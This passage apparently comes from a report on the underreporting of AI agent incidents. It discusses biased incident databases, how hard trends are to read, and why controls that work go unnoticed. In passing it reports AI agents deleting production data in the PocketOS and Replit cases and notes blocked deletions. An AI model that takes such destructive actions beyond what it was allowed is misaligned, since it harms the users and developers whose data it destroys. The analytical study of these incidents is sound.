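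Companies have little reason to publish an agent's mistake if they can repair it quietly. Halamish and Tokarev think data leaks and weak access rules are especially underreported, because the damage is often invisible. The PocketOS and Replit cases became known because Crane and Lemkin posted about them while still angry. A large company might have asked its staff to keep quiet and settled privately with its supplier. The Medicare breach became public only because OpenAI searched its old records and told the government.

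Incident databases reflect how the press covers incidents and what people choose to submit. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the Replit deletion based on submitted news reports. The OECD's database uses AI to write entries from news articles. One OECD entry, *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026), records a security vendor's warning as a "hazard", although the article described no actual harm. The label is correct under the OECD's definitions, but a count of entries would mix warnings with real damage. After review, Halamish and Tokarev kept only about 5% of the records they had collected.

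The trend over time is also hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. Agent use was growing quickly over this period, and nobody publishes a count of agent-hours. If reports rose fivefold while agent-hours rose tenfold, the number of reported incidents per agent-hour would have halved.

Nearly every public account is about a control that was missing or failed, because people rarely report prevented incidents. If a database refuses an agent's deletion because the credential is read-only, the agent receives an error and the developer may never mention it. Controls that work well can therefore go unnoticed. The three blocked actions that Anthropic described from its own staff are a rare public example of controls that worked.

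It is risky to treat the control most often missing in incident reports as the most important one, because the reports contain no information about machines where nothing went wrong. Suppose that 90 of 100 published deletions involved a token with broad access. If 90% of all agent work happens on machines with such tokens, deletions are no more frequent there, per unit of work, than elsewhere. If only 50% does, they are nine times as frequent. The incident reports would look the same in both cases.
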